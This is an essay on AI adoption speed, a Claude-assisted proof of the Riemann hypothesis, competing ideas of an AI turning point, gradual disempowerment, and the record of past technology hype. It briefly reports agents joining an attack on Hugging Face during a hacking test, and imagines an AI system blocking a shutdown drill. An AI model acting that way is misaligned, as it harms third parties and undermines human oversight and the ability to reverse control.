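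Large companies are adopting AI without much visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures come from managers' own reports, and profit is a poor measure of productivity because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worse possibility in legal services, where both sides in a dispute may use AI to produce more work for each other without making anyone else better off.

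Software is further along in this process than most industries, and it already shows a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effect at successive steps, from writing code to how many people downloaded the result. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that coding activity rose by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This could happen if writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and people do the rest at their old speed. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by about 30%. Downloads need not rise at all, because AI hasn't given users more time to try new programs.

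The labour market looks normal overall, except for young workers. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but not of AI's dangers. He noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a large gap for such a new technology, but gradual change might look like this, since it is easier for a firm to hire fewer beginners than to reorganise everyone else.

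### Why AI might not wait for cautious firms

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, wrote the fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the two looked at the most careful adopters, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may need meetings, contracts and training before it buys a sepsis detector, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on her phone and ask whether she has missed anything.

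AI can spread this way because it runs on equipment that people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language, so nobody had to build a power station or learn to operate a dynamo. This fits the table above, where the technologies that upgraded existing networks had the shortest lags. Alexander and colleagues compare using a chatbot to consulting a paralegal, which a lawyer can do without redesigning the firm.

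Both sides cite surveys of doctors. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which matches Alexander's experience as a doctor in San Francisco. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American Medical Association, which found that a majority used AI in some way, often to transcribe notes, but that only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 76% and 12% is so wide that the questions or the doctors surveyed must have differed, so neither figure shows how quickly medicine is changing.

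Alexander and colleagues also object to counting hours of use. Most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but the site transformed shopping. An official could ask AI for a tariff policy in a single session and affect the world economy. Several news outlets suspected this had happened in April 2025, because the American government's tariffs matched a formula that popular chatbots suggested. The government denied it.

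Spending on AI is harder to dismiss as idle curiosity. A comment on Second Thoughts argues that growth in AI companies' revenue should count for far more than anecdotes about difficult integration. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of over $105 billion a year, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). Few industries have ever grown so quickly. That is still less than a thousandth of world output, though customers presumably gain more than they pay. A company can also buy AI for years before it works out how to use it well, just as some factories bought electric motors but kept their old drive shafts.

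AI could also help to install itself. An AI agent can train staff and write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor couldn't redraw a factory's floor plan. But AI still needs a good deal of human help. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work, an expense it would presumably avoid if the models could do this alone. How soon AI will need less help is one of the main uncertainties in any forecast of how quickly it will spread.

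Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued in February 2026 that self-improving technology doesn't imply self-accelerating adoption, because organisations remain slow. The title of Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) raises a difficulty with this argument. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described how new firms with new methods drive out old ones. A law firm that needs twenty years to reorganise may lose its clients in five to one that began with AI. Electrification worked partly like this, as new factories went up faster than owners converted old ones. But electrification still took decades, and a new firm needs customers and often a licence.

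The AI Futures Project's central argument is that its scenario needs only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. The companies are skilled users, face little regulation and already use their latest models for research. If that research produced superintelligence, slow adoption elsewhere would barely delay its arrival, and the superintelligence could then help remove the other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

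Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for real-world experience. Alexander and colleagues think AI will need less and less of it. Self-driving cars took two decades, but a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so they see no law of nature that makes learning on the road slow. This is a good reply about learning but a weaker one about permission, since a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need government permission to use the road.

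Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers, who don't wait for permission, can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case about misuse therefore rests on a separate argument, that society can strengthen its defences in time. AI agents that break the rules can also affect organisations that haven't adopted them. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

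### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over work gradually, because each automated task leaves another task as the bottleneck. They also agreed that strong AGI will not be normal in any respect if companies build and deploy it within the next decade.

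So the two groups disagree mainly about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace. The AI 2027 group expects it to come from AI companies automating their own research. The three members who took part in the discussion gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both groups expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with AI still unable to make new scientific discoveries independently. The expectation about discoveries is already in doubt. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned that the rest might contain errors. Although mathematics needs no laboratories or patients, AI seems to have reached original work in it sooner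 than the joint statement expected. Meanwhile, firms' use of AI has grown by a few percentage points a year, which fits the argument that diffusion is slower than invention.

Narayanan and Kapoor did worse with a prediction about AI's abilities, that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests, but it is close to the sort of result Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect.

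They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also think any error would probably be total, because the parts of their view of how technology changes society depend on one another. Several years of slow adoption would therefore give only limited reassurance. The AI 2027 group also expects slow adoption until AI can do the research by itself.

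## How would anyone know that the turning point had come?

Both sides of the argument over adoption expect working life to look fairly ordinary until AI can do research by itself, so offices and factories are poor places to look for a turning point. In November 2026, many people thought they had seen it in pure mathematics, in a proof that no human had read all the way through. In response to the proof, Elon Musk welcomed his followers to the singularity, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving.

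### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how often prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is a thousand. Riemann himself proposed that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on one line, and these zeros control the errors.

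Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, instead of publishing a paper. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He and Claude had worked on it for about six weeks. By his account, he steered them towards a promising analogy, and Claude then "far outpaced" him "near the finish line".

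A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean). They had to check that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier. Two independent tools found that its final statement matched the definition already in Mathlib, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A bug in the checking software could also have let a false step through, so the communities ran several checkers, including some that other programmers had written in different languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that one of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the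 main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

The proof is almost certainly correct. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, said that mathematicians knew this but "just don't know what the proof is" (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). The same article repeats Alpöge's statement that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days after the announcement, Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke and that he had made the text as long as he could. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

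The code has since become much shorter. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describe what happened next.

| Days after the announcement | Development |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
| 5 | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, publish a version of about 76,000 lines |
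| 9 | Axiom Math announces an extension to a wider family of functions, which outsiders have only partly checked |
| 12 | Olga Holtz of Berkeley publishes a six-page note on the logical core of the argument |

Holtz considers a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). She shows that if this sum stays under a particular ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off Riemann's line would push the sum above that ceiling. She doesn't show that the sum stays under the ceiling, which is the hardest part, and her readers still depend on the Lean proof for that.

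Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has divided the main argument into 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be large. As a very simple example, the only whole number from 0 to 999 that 1,000 divides exactly is 0. The second version of Rubinstein's draft was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

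The proof's original length was therefore a bad measure of how far it was beyond human understanding. But AI did much of the shortening and helped write the explanations, so mathematicians are relying on AI even to find out what it did.

### How surprising was it?

Few people expected the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, and as recently as July in the 2040s, though he notes that many of them rarely update their forecasts. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had speculated in October about 2050. Claude gave a probability of 0.05% when someone asked it about a 40-day window.

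Surprise is weak evidence of a jump in ability, however, because steady progress on a hard problem stays invisible until the problem is solved. Progress in the months before November seems to have been fast but gradual. In May an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In August Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, showed that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous record of just over five twelfths. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October it announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one.

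Even so, the last step impressed people who had followed the earlier ones. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see a proof of quasi-Riemann in his lifetime, and he called the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Nobody has a way to measure whether that shock reflects one year of progress or ten.

### Five ideas of a turning point

Musk wrote in a post on 22 November that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint. He named no model and gave no evidence. He treats the turning point as a level of ability, which a machine reaches when it does intellectual work that the best people could not do. But the date depends on which work one chooses. If the work is chess, the date could be 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

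Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* sets out Wang's argument. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at a mathematics contest for teenagers, whose hardest problems demand more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or programming. Over the next two years, researchers supplied the missing practical knowledge, and AI became very good at programming too. Now AI has helped to solve a problem harder than almost any in other fields, including AI research, so Wang expects it to automate AI research next. For him, the turning point is when machines take over their own improvement, and it is still ahead.

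Wang's argument rests on one successful example, programming, which did follow contest mathematics. It also puts every kind of work on a single scale of difficulty, but Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The obstacles Wang thinks remain, "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", are close to the ones Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Wang may be right that intelligence is no longer the bottleneck, but the process could still be slow.

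Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for a warning that would come before the turning point. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so nobody could make a bomb from it yet. But most of the work of enrichment comes before the 15% mark, and the same equipment can do the rest.

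Naming the problem beforehand matters because companies then can't pick one that AI has already solved. Suppose AI can solve 2% of famous open problems and companies try it on 500. They will announce ten successes, and the public won't hear about the other 490 attempts. Solving a problem that everyone had chosen in advance is much better evidence of general mathematical ability.

It is less clear that people had picked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an alarm. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), somebody asks an imaginary AI to prove the hypothesis, and the AI turns the solar system into computing material to do so. The example shows how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, not that a machine able to prove the hypothesis would be dangerous.

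Yudkowsky also argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. This is plausible for algorithms. But some ideas in AI research can only be tested with an expensive training run, whereas Lean can reject a faulty step without anyone building or training anything.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk that there is still no car that can drive itself everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also pointed out that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old, as El Cronista (2026) reports. His standard for the turning point would require machines to match people in all abilities, including physical ones. Alexander and colleagues used a similar example of a teenage driver to argue that learning to drive needn't take decades, which is compatible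 with LeCun's point.

LeCun's objection is a good one against Musk, because a system that can't drive is not unequivocally superior to people. It is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Wang, who are worried about research done on computers.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson distinguishes proving a conjecture from inventing a theory. On that view, the turning point would come when AI produces new concepts of its own. For example, a person who knows only the counting numbers can't subtract three from two, however quickly they calculate, until someone thinks of negative numbers. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because they expected its proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or at least a new connection between existing kinds.

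The August result supports Wilson's caution. *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (Ye, 2026) points out that its two key ingredients had both been in print for over two decades, and asks whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude. The November proof may be different. Keating thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, while his Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was conceptually new. It will be a sign of theory if mathematicians start using the November proof's ideas on unrelated problems. Axiom Math's extension, if it holds up, would be a modest beginning, since it applies the method to closely related functions.

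De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight, which would disqualify the AI's Riemann proof for now. That may be a good definition of a proof, but it doesn't change what the machine can do. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a researcher who said, within a week of the announcement, that AI lacked real creativity because it had never posed a *question* as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and he is right if the researcher had earlier said that a proof would be enough.

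### The trouble with declarations

By Sam Altman's account, the turning point came well over a year before Musk declared it. In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay of June 2025, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that it would feel gradual to the people living through it. He repeated the claim in July 2026, and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, made his own declaration the same month.

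These dates, and a dozen others, can all be right only if the singularity is a process rather than an event. People therefore learn little from such a declaration unless it comes with a prediction that could fail. In his essay, Altman expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do useful tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The year's mathematics bears out the first prediction, if a proof counts as an insight. But such systems could have appeared even if progress slowed soon afterwards, so their arrival doesn't confirm that a takeoff is under way.

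His remark about how it feels is harder to use, because daily life would seem to change gradually during a slow transition and also, for a long time, during a fast one that began inside a few laboratories.

The people making the announcements also have money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading the day before Alpöge's note appeared, a coincidence he called "horrible". Share prices aren't a neutral guide either. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost its entire gain for 2026 in the week of the greatest mathematical news in decades.

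In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember November as the moment when they *realised* that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. The overtaking itself could have happened earlier or still be incomplete.

### A point of no return with no date

The turning point could also pass without anyone noticing. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. As AI became better than human experts at one job after another, employers would need fewer workers and put fewer people in charge of decisions. AI would produce more of the culture. Governments would use AI to do most of their work, which would make them efficient but leave little room for democratic participation. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it, but institutions would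 slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually people would be unable to reverse the change.

Such a stage could pass unnoticed. Suppose a city has 200 caseworkers who each decide five benefit claims a day, or 1,000 in total. The city hands the decisions to an AI system, and the caseworkers supervise it. Every year 15 of them retire and the city doesn't replace them. In an emergency each could decide eight claims a day, so the city needs at least 125 caseworkers to manage without the system. After five years it has exactly 125. When the next one retires, the city loses the ability to go back, but the retirement looks like any other.

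The city could reverse its loss by hiring and training new people. The loss becomes permanent, or nearly so, if the experienced staff who could have taught them are also gone, or if the officials who would have to order the change also depend on the system for advice. Kulveit and colleagues fear that many parts of society could come to depend on AI in this way at once, leaving none able to repair the others.

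Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks (2025) ends differently. She expects manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations to wear down a society's resilience together until a shock sets off a collapse. The collapse would be visible, but the same society might have survived that shock ten years earlier. In that case, the turning point would lie somewhere in those ten years, and historians would disagree about when it came.

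In his August critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks both accounts leave out people. He writes that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include feedback, but only the kind that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although history is full of resistance, conflict and trends that reversed. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

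Jedlička adds that people react to what they believe is happening, whether or not it is. A sound bank fails if enough customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. In the same way, expecting a technological singularity could cause what he calls a social singularity, an abrupt break in politics and society, before the technological one happens or even if it never does.

The reaction to Wang's post in November looked a little like this. The post had more than eight million views within half a day, and Lichtenberg quotes alarmed replies from both Barack Obama's former speechwriter and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times. Wang then stressed that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months.

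This doesn't disprove gradual disempowerment, but it makes it less likely to happen unopposed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and protests work partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI removes those needs, people may object just as strongly but have less effect. Resistance is therefore most useful early, when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička's critique shows that people would have many chances to change course, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so in time.

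### Signs that could settle it

People could recognize the turning point better from measurements than from declarations, if they looked at how the rate of progress changes instead of waiting for an impressive result. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The table shows how many months each further 15 points would take in three hypothetical futures.

| | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
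|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One jump | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Accelerating feedback | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

After the second gain, the jump looks like the most alarming of the three. Only the third gain shows that it was a single lucky discovery, while the intervals in the last row keep shrinking. In that row, the third gain ends after about 25 months and the same pattern would reach infinity at month 36, so an observer who waited for three intervals would have less than a year to act. Researchers would also need tests hard enough to keep the index working.

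Economic growth is a slower and noisier sign. World output grew by about 6% in 2021, mostly because it had shrunk the year before. Several years of rising growth without a slump beforehand would be much stronger evidence, but by then the systems responsible would have been in use for years.

Another sign would be a growing gap between what has been discovered and what people understand. Computers checked the Riemann proof in a day, and AI shortened it within a week. Before the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize, it requires publication, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). If mathematicians need six months to digest a major result and AI produces one every two months, after two years they will have twelve results and understand four. A growing backlog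 would show that research was advancing faster than people could judge it, even if each new result were only a little better than the last. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Tao's proposal that mathematicians give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion".

To find out whether decisions are still reversible, somebody has to try reversing them. The city in the example could switch its system off for one day every year, much as hospitals test their backup generators, and count the claims that its staff decide. At first, 200 caseworkers working at emergency speed would decide 1,600. After five years the staff would decide 1,000, which is exactly enough, and a year later they would decide 880. If control were lost abruptly, the drill would go well one year and be impossible the next, perhaps because the system or its owner blocked it. If control were lost gradually,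 the count would fall every year, and the city would notice early enough to start hiring.

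## What became of earlier technologies that were expected to save the world?

Many people who expect a singularity, sudden or gradual, also expect it to rescue humanity. Earlier generations had similar hopes for the telegraph, the aeroplane and nuclear power, and enough time has passed to compare those hopes with the results. A list of failed predictions would prove little, because people remember the embarrassing ones best, so a fair comparison must also include inventions that saved millions of lives.

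Six technologies fell well short of what people hoped for.

| Technology | Promise | What it delivered | How long that took | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzler's machines | John Adolphus Etzler, 1833: a paradise without labour within ten years | One modest field trial | 12 years | Nearly everything |
| Atlantic telegraph | President Buchanan and others, 1858: lasting peace | Same-day news across the ocean | 8 years | Peace |
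| Aeroplane | Orville Wright and American enthusiasts, 1900s to 1940s: an end to war, and a plane for every family | Fast, safe travel for billions of passengers a year | About 50 years | Peace, equality and the family plane |
| Nuclear power | Lewis Strauss, 1954: electricity "too cheap to meter" | About 17% of the world's electricity at its peak, and 9% now | About 40 years to the peak | The price |
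| One Laptop per Child | Nicholas Negroponte, 2005: better education through a $100 laptop | Better computer skills | A year or so in Peru | Learning |
| Mass online courses | Sebastian Thrun and others, 2012: the best university teaching for anyone | Free lectures for millions | About a year | Completion and equal access |

### Paradise in ten years

Etzler, a German immigrant to the United States, promised to provide everything desirable "without labor, and without pay", and gave calculations to support this. He assumed that the wind on a hundred square feet of sail gives one horsepower, so a screen 200 feet high and a mile long would give 10,000 horsepower, or the work of 200,000 men. He counted a horse as ten men, and doubled the figure because he thought men needed to rest half the time. One such screen on every square mile of the globe, oceans included, would do 80,000 times the work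 of all humanity. Because the wind sometimes drops, he suggested using it to pump water uphill and running machines from the water as it fell, a method power companies now use to store energy.

Thoreau reviewed the book in *Paradise (to be) Regained* (1843), after the ten years had passed, and found "no signs of Eden yet". He accepted that nature offers plenty of power. His practical objection was that the schemes needed time, men and money.

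The opening of Steven Stoll's history *The Great Delusion*, published by Macmillan, describes how Etzler's followers tested a machine called the Satellite near Oxford in September 1845, in front of 800 people. Etzler had designed it to plough, sow, harvest, fell trees and dig canals, with ropes bringing power from a reservoir filled by twelve windmills. The mechanic couldn't follow the whole design, so he built a smaller version and pulled it with a steam engine. It ploughed eighty acres in three days at less than three miles an hour, which didn't impress a crowd that had seen locomotives travel at forty miles an hour. Many of Etzler's followers put their hopes in a colony in Venezuela, where disease killed a number of the settlers and the rest scattered.

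Some of Etzler's predictions look more accurate today. Wind and sunlight produce a large and growing share of the world's electricity, and people can travel much faster than the thousand miles a day he promised. But he also expected people to stop quarrelling over their livelihoods, just as nobody would quarrel over drinking water beside a mighty river.

### Peace by wire and by air

In August 1858 Queen Victoria and President James Buchanan exchanged greetings through a new cable under the Atlantic. Buchanan hoped it would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations". Many people thought wars grew out of misunderstandings, which faster news could clear up, and they had some evidence. British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their governments' representatives had signed a peace treaty, because the news had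 not yet crossed the Atlantic.

The Queen's 98-word message took 16 hours to send, and the cable failed within weeks. A lasting cable followed in 1866, and merchants who had waited ten days or more for prices from across the ocean could now get them the same day.

But a telegram could also start a war. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened one about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it sounded insulting, then gave it to the newspapers. France declared war within a week. Slow messages could even help keep the peace. In 1861 an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. No Atlantic cable was working, so messages took weeks, which gave both governments time to calm down. Britain and the United States have not fought each other since 1858, so Buchanan's hope came true in its narrowest sense, but there is little reason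 to credit the cable.

Orville Wright wrote in 1917 that he and his brother had expected the airplane to make further wars "practically impossible". They thought armies would watch each other from the air, so none could win by surprise. But in 1911, eight years after the brothers' first flight, an Italian pilot had dropped bombs on Libya.

Joseph Corn's *The Winged Gospel* (1983) is a history of Americans' enthusiasm for flying, which raised hopes so fervent that he compares them to a religion. Many people expected a plane in every garage. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, the official in charge of civil aviation, proposed one that would cost about $700, roughly the price of a car. Some women and Black Americans hoped their skill as pilots would overcome prejudice against them.

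Flying did become very safe, and airlines carry over four billion passengers a year. But small planes never became as cheap or as easy to use as cars, and being a skilled pilot didn't ensure equal treatment. An airline hired Marlon Green, a Black former Air Force pilot, only after the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1963.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, spoke to a meeting of science writers in September 1954. In the passage that Daily Kos quotes, he expected the next generation to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter", know famine only from history, travel fast and safely, and live much longer. He called all this "a forecast of an age of peace".

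People still argue about which technology Strauss meant by "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy atoms. Fusion, which joins light ones, has yet to supply commercial power. Thomas Wellock, in *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history for the American nuclear regulator, reports that Donald Hintz, chairman of an industry group, complained in 2003 that the quotation had plagued the industry and said Strauss had meant fusion. This is possible, because fusion research was secret and Strauss could not have named it. Wellock concludes that Strauss meant fission but was speaking for himself. In the same speech, Strauss said that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, but that he personally had "no such inhibition". He used the phrase again in a New York Times interview a day later, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (2018).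 A former commissioner recalled that nobody had taken the remark very seriously.

"Too cheap to meter" means that measuring each customer's use would cost more than it was worth, so everyone would still pay a flat fee, as many people now do for the internet. Nuclear electricity never became nearly that cheap, mainly because uranium is a small part of its cost. If a household pays 15 cents for a unit of electricity, with 6 cents going to wires and billing, 8 to building and running the power station, and 1 to fuel, free fuel would cut the bill by only about 7%.

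Strauss's other forecasts did better. The Atlantic Council judges that much of what he predicted had come true by 2018, including faster travel, better health and the end of famines as people knew them in 1954. But one of the worst famines in history struck China only five years after the speech, and wars still cause famines today. Life expectancy in the United States has risen from about 70 years to 79, a real gain but hardly the "far longer" lifespan he predicted, and the age of peace he forecast did not arrive.

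### Laptops and lectures

Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, called One Laptop per Child "an education project, not a laptop project". He hoped to supply at least 100 million cheap, sturdy laptops within a few years. The project distributed two or three million, and each cost closer to $200 than $100.

The effect of school laptops on education is unusually well measured. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) followed 531 rural primary schools in Peru for ten years, 296 of which had been randomly chosen to receive laptops in 2009. Pupils in those schools did no better academically than pupils in the other schools, and were no more likely to finish school or go to university.

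The trial was large enough to rule out even small benefits. According to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), a summary by the researchers, the data exclude gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point, but this result is barely significant. The comparison schools later received some laptops, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would hide part of any effect, but the gap in laptops between the groups remained wide throughout.

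The laptops improved children's skill at using them by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average child to about the 66th percentile. The children's scores on tests of reasoning and verbal fluency did not improve. Most teachers received some training, but their digital skills didn't improve, and they used the computers only slightly more in class than teachers elsewhere.

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, offered university lectures and exercises to anyone with an internet connection. In 2011 about 160,000 people signed up for a Stanford course on AI that Sebastian Thrun taught with a colleague. Thrun then founded the company Udacity and told Wired in 2012 that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world might provide higher education.

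Most people who signed up for such courses did not finish. *HarvardX and MITx: The First Year of Open Online Courses* (Ho and colleagues, 2014) counted 841,687 registrations for 17 courses and 43,196 certificates, about 5%. More than a third of registrants never opened the course materials. Completion did not improve later: in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that only about 3% of participants finished their courses in 2017–18, and that most came from affluent countries.

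These figures somewhat understate how well the courses worked, because registering is free and someone who only wanted to watch two lectures has not failed by leaving after them. Among participants who had paid for the chance to earn a certificate, 46% finished. But paying students are a small and determined group, and the courses were supposed to reach everyone.

Trials with students who needed more help went badly. In spring 2013 San José State University and Udacity offered three introductory courses for credit, and no more than about half the students passed each one. Pass rates rose that summer, when many of the students already had degrees. In randomised trials with about 250,000 students, René Kizilcec and colleagues (2020) tested whether short exercises, such as planning when to study, could help students finish their courses. The planning exercise increased activity in the first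 few weeks but didn't raise completion overall.

Online teaching worked better when it came with admission, grades and a degree. Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science began in 2014, cost about $7,000 and enrolled thousands of people. Joshua Goodman and colleagues (2019) found that it mostly attracted working adults who would not otherwise have taken a degree. The programme therefore increased access, though only for people who were already well qualified.

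### Four inventions that kept their promises

The successes had more specific aims from the start.

| Technology | Promise | What it solved | How long that took | What it left unsolved | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccination | Edward Jenner, 1801: the "annihilation" of smallpox | It ended the disease | 181 years from the first vaccination to the last natural case | Other infectious diseases | Most people now have no immunity to smallpox |
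| Synthetic fertiliser | William Crookes, 1898: chemists would prevent a shortage of wheat | It helps to feed about half the world | 15 years to the first factory, and decades more to widespread use | Hunger caused by poverty and war | Explosives, polluted water and a greenhouse gas |
| Penicillin | Newspapers in the 1940s: a wonder drug | It cured many deadly infections | 16 years from discovery to mass production | Viruses, and patients who get no treatment | Resistant bacteria |
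| Oral rehydration | The Lancet, 1978: perhaps the century's most important medical advance | It prevents most deaths from dehydration | About ten years from the first trials to a worldwide programme | The dirty water that causes diarrhoea | None of comparable size |

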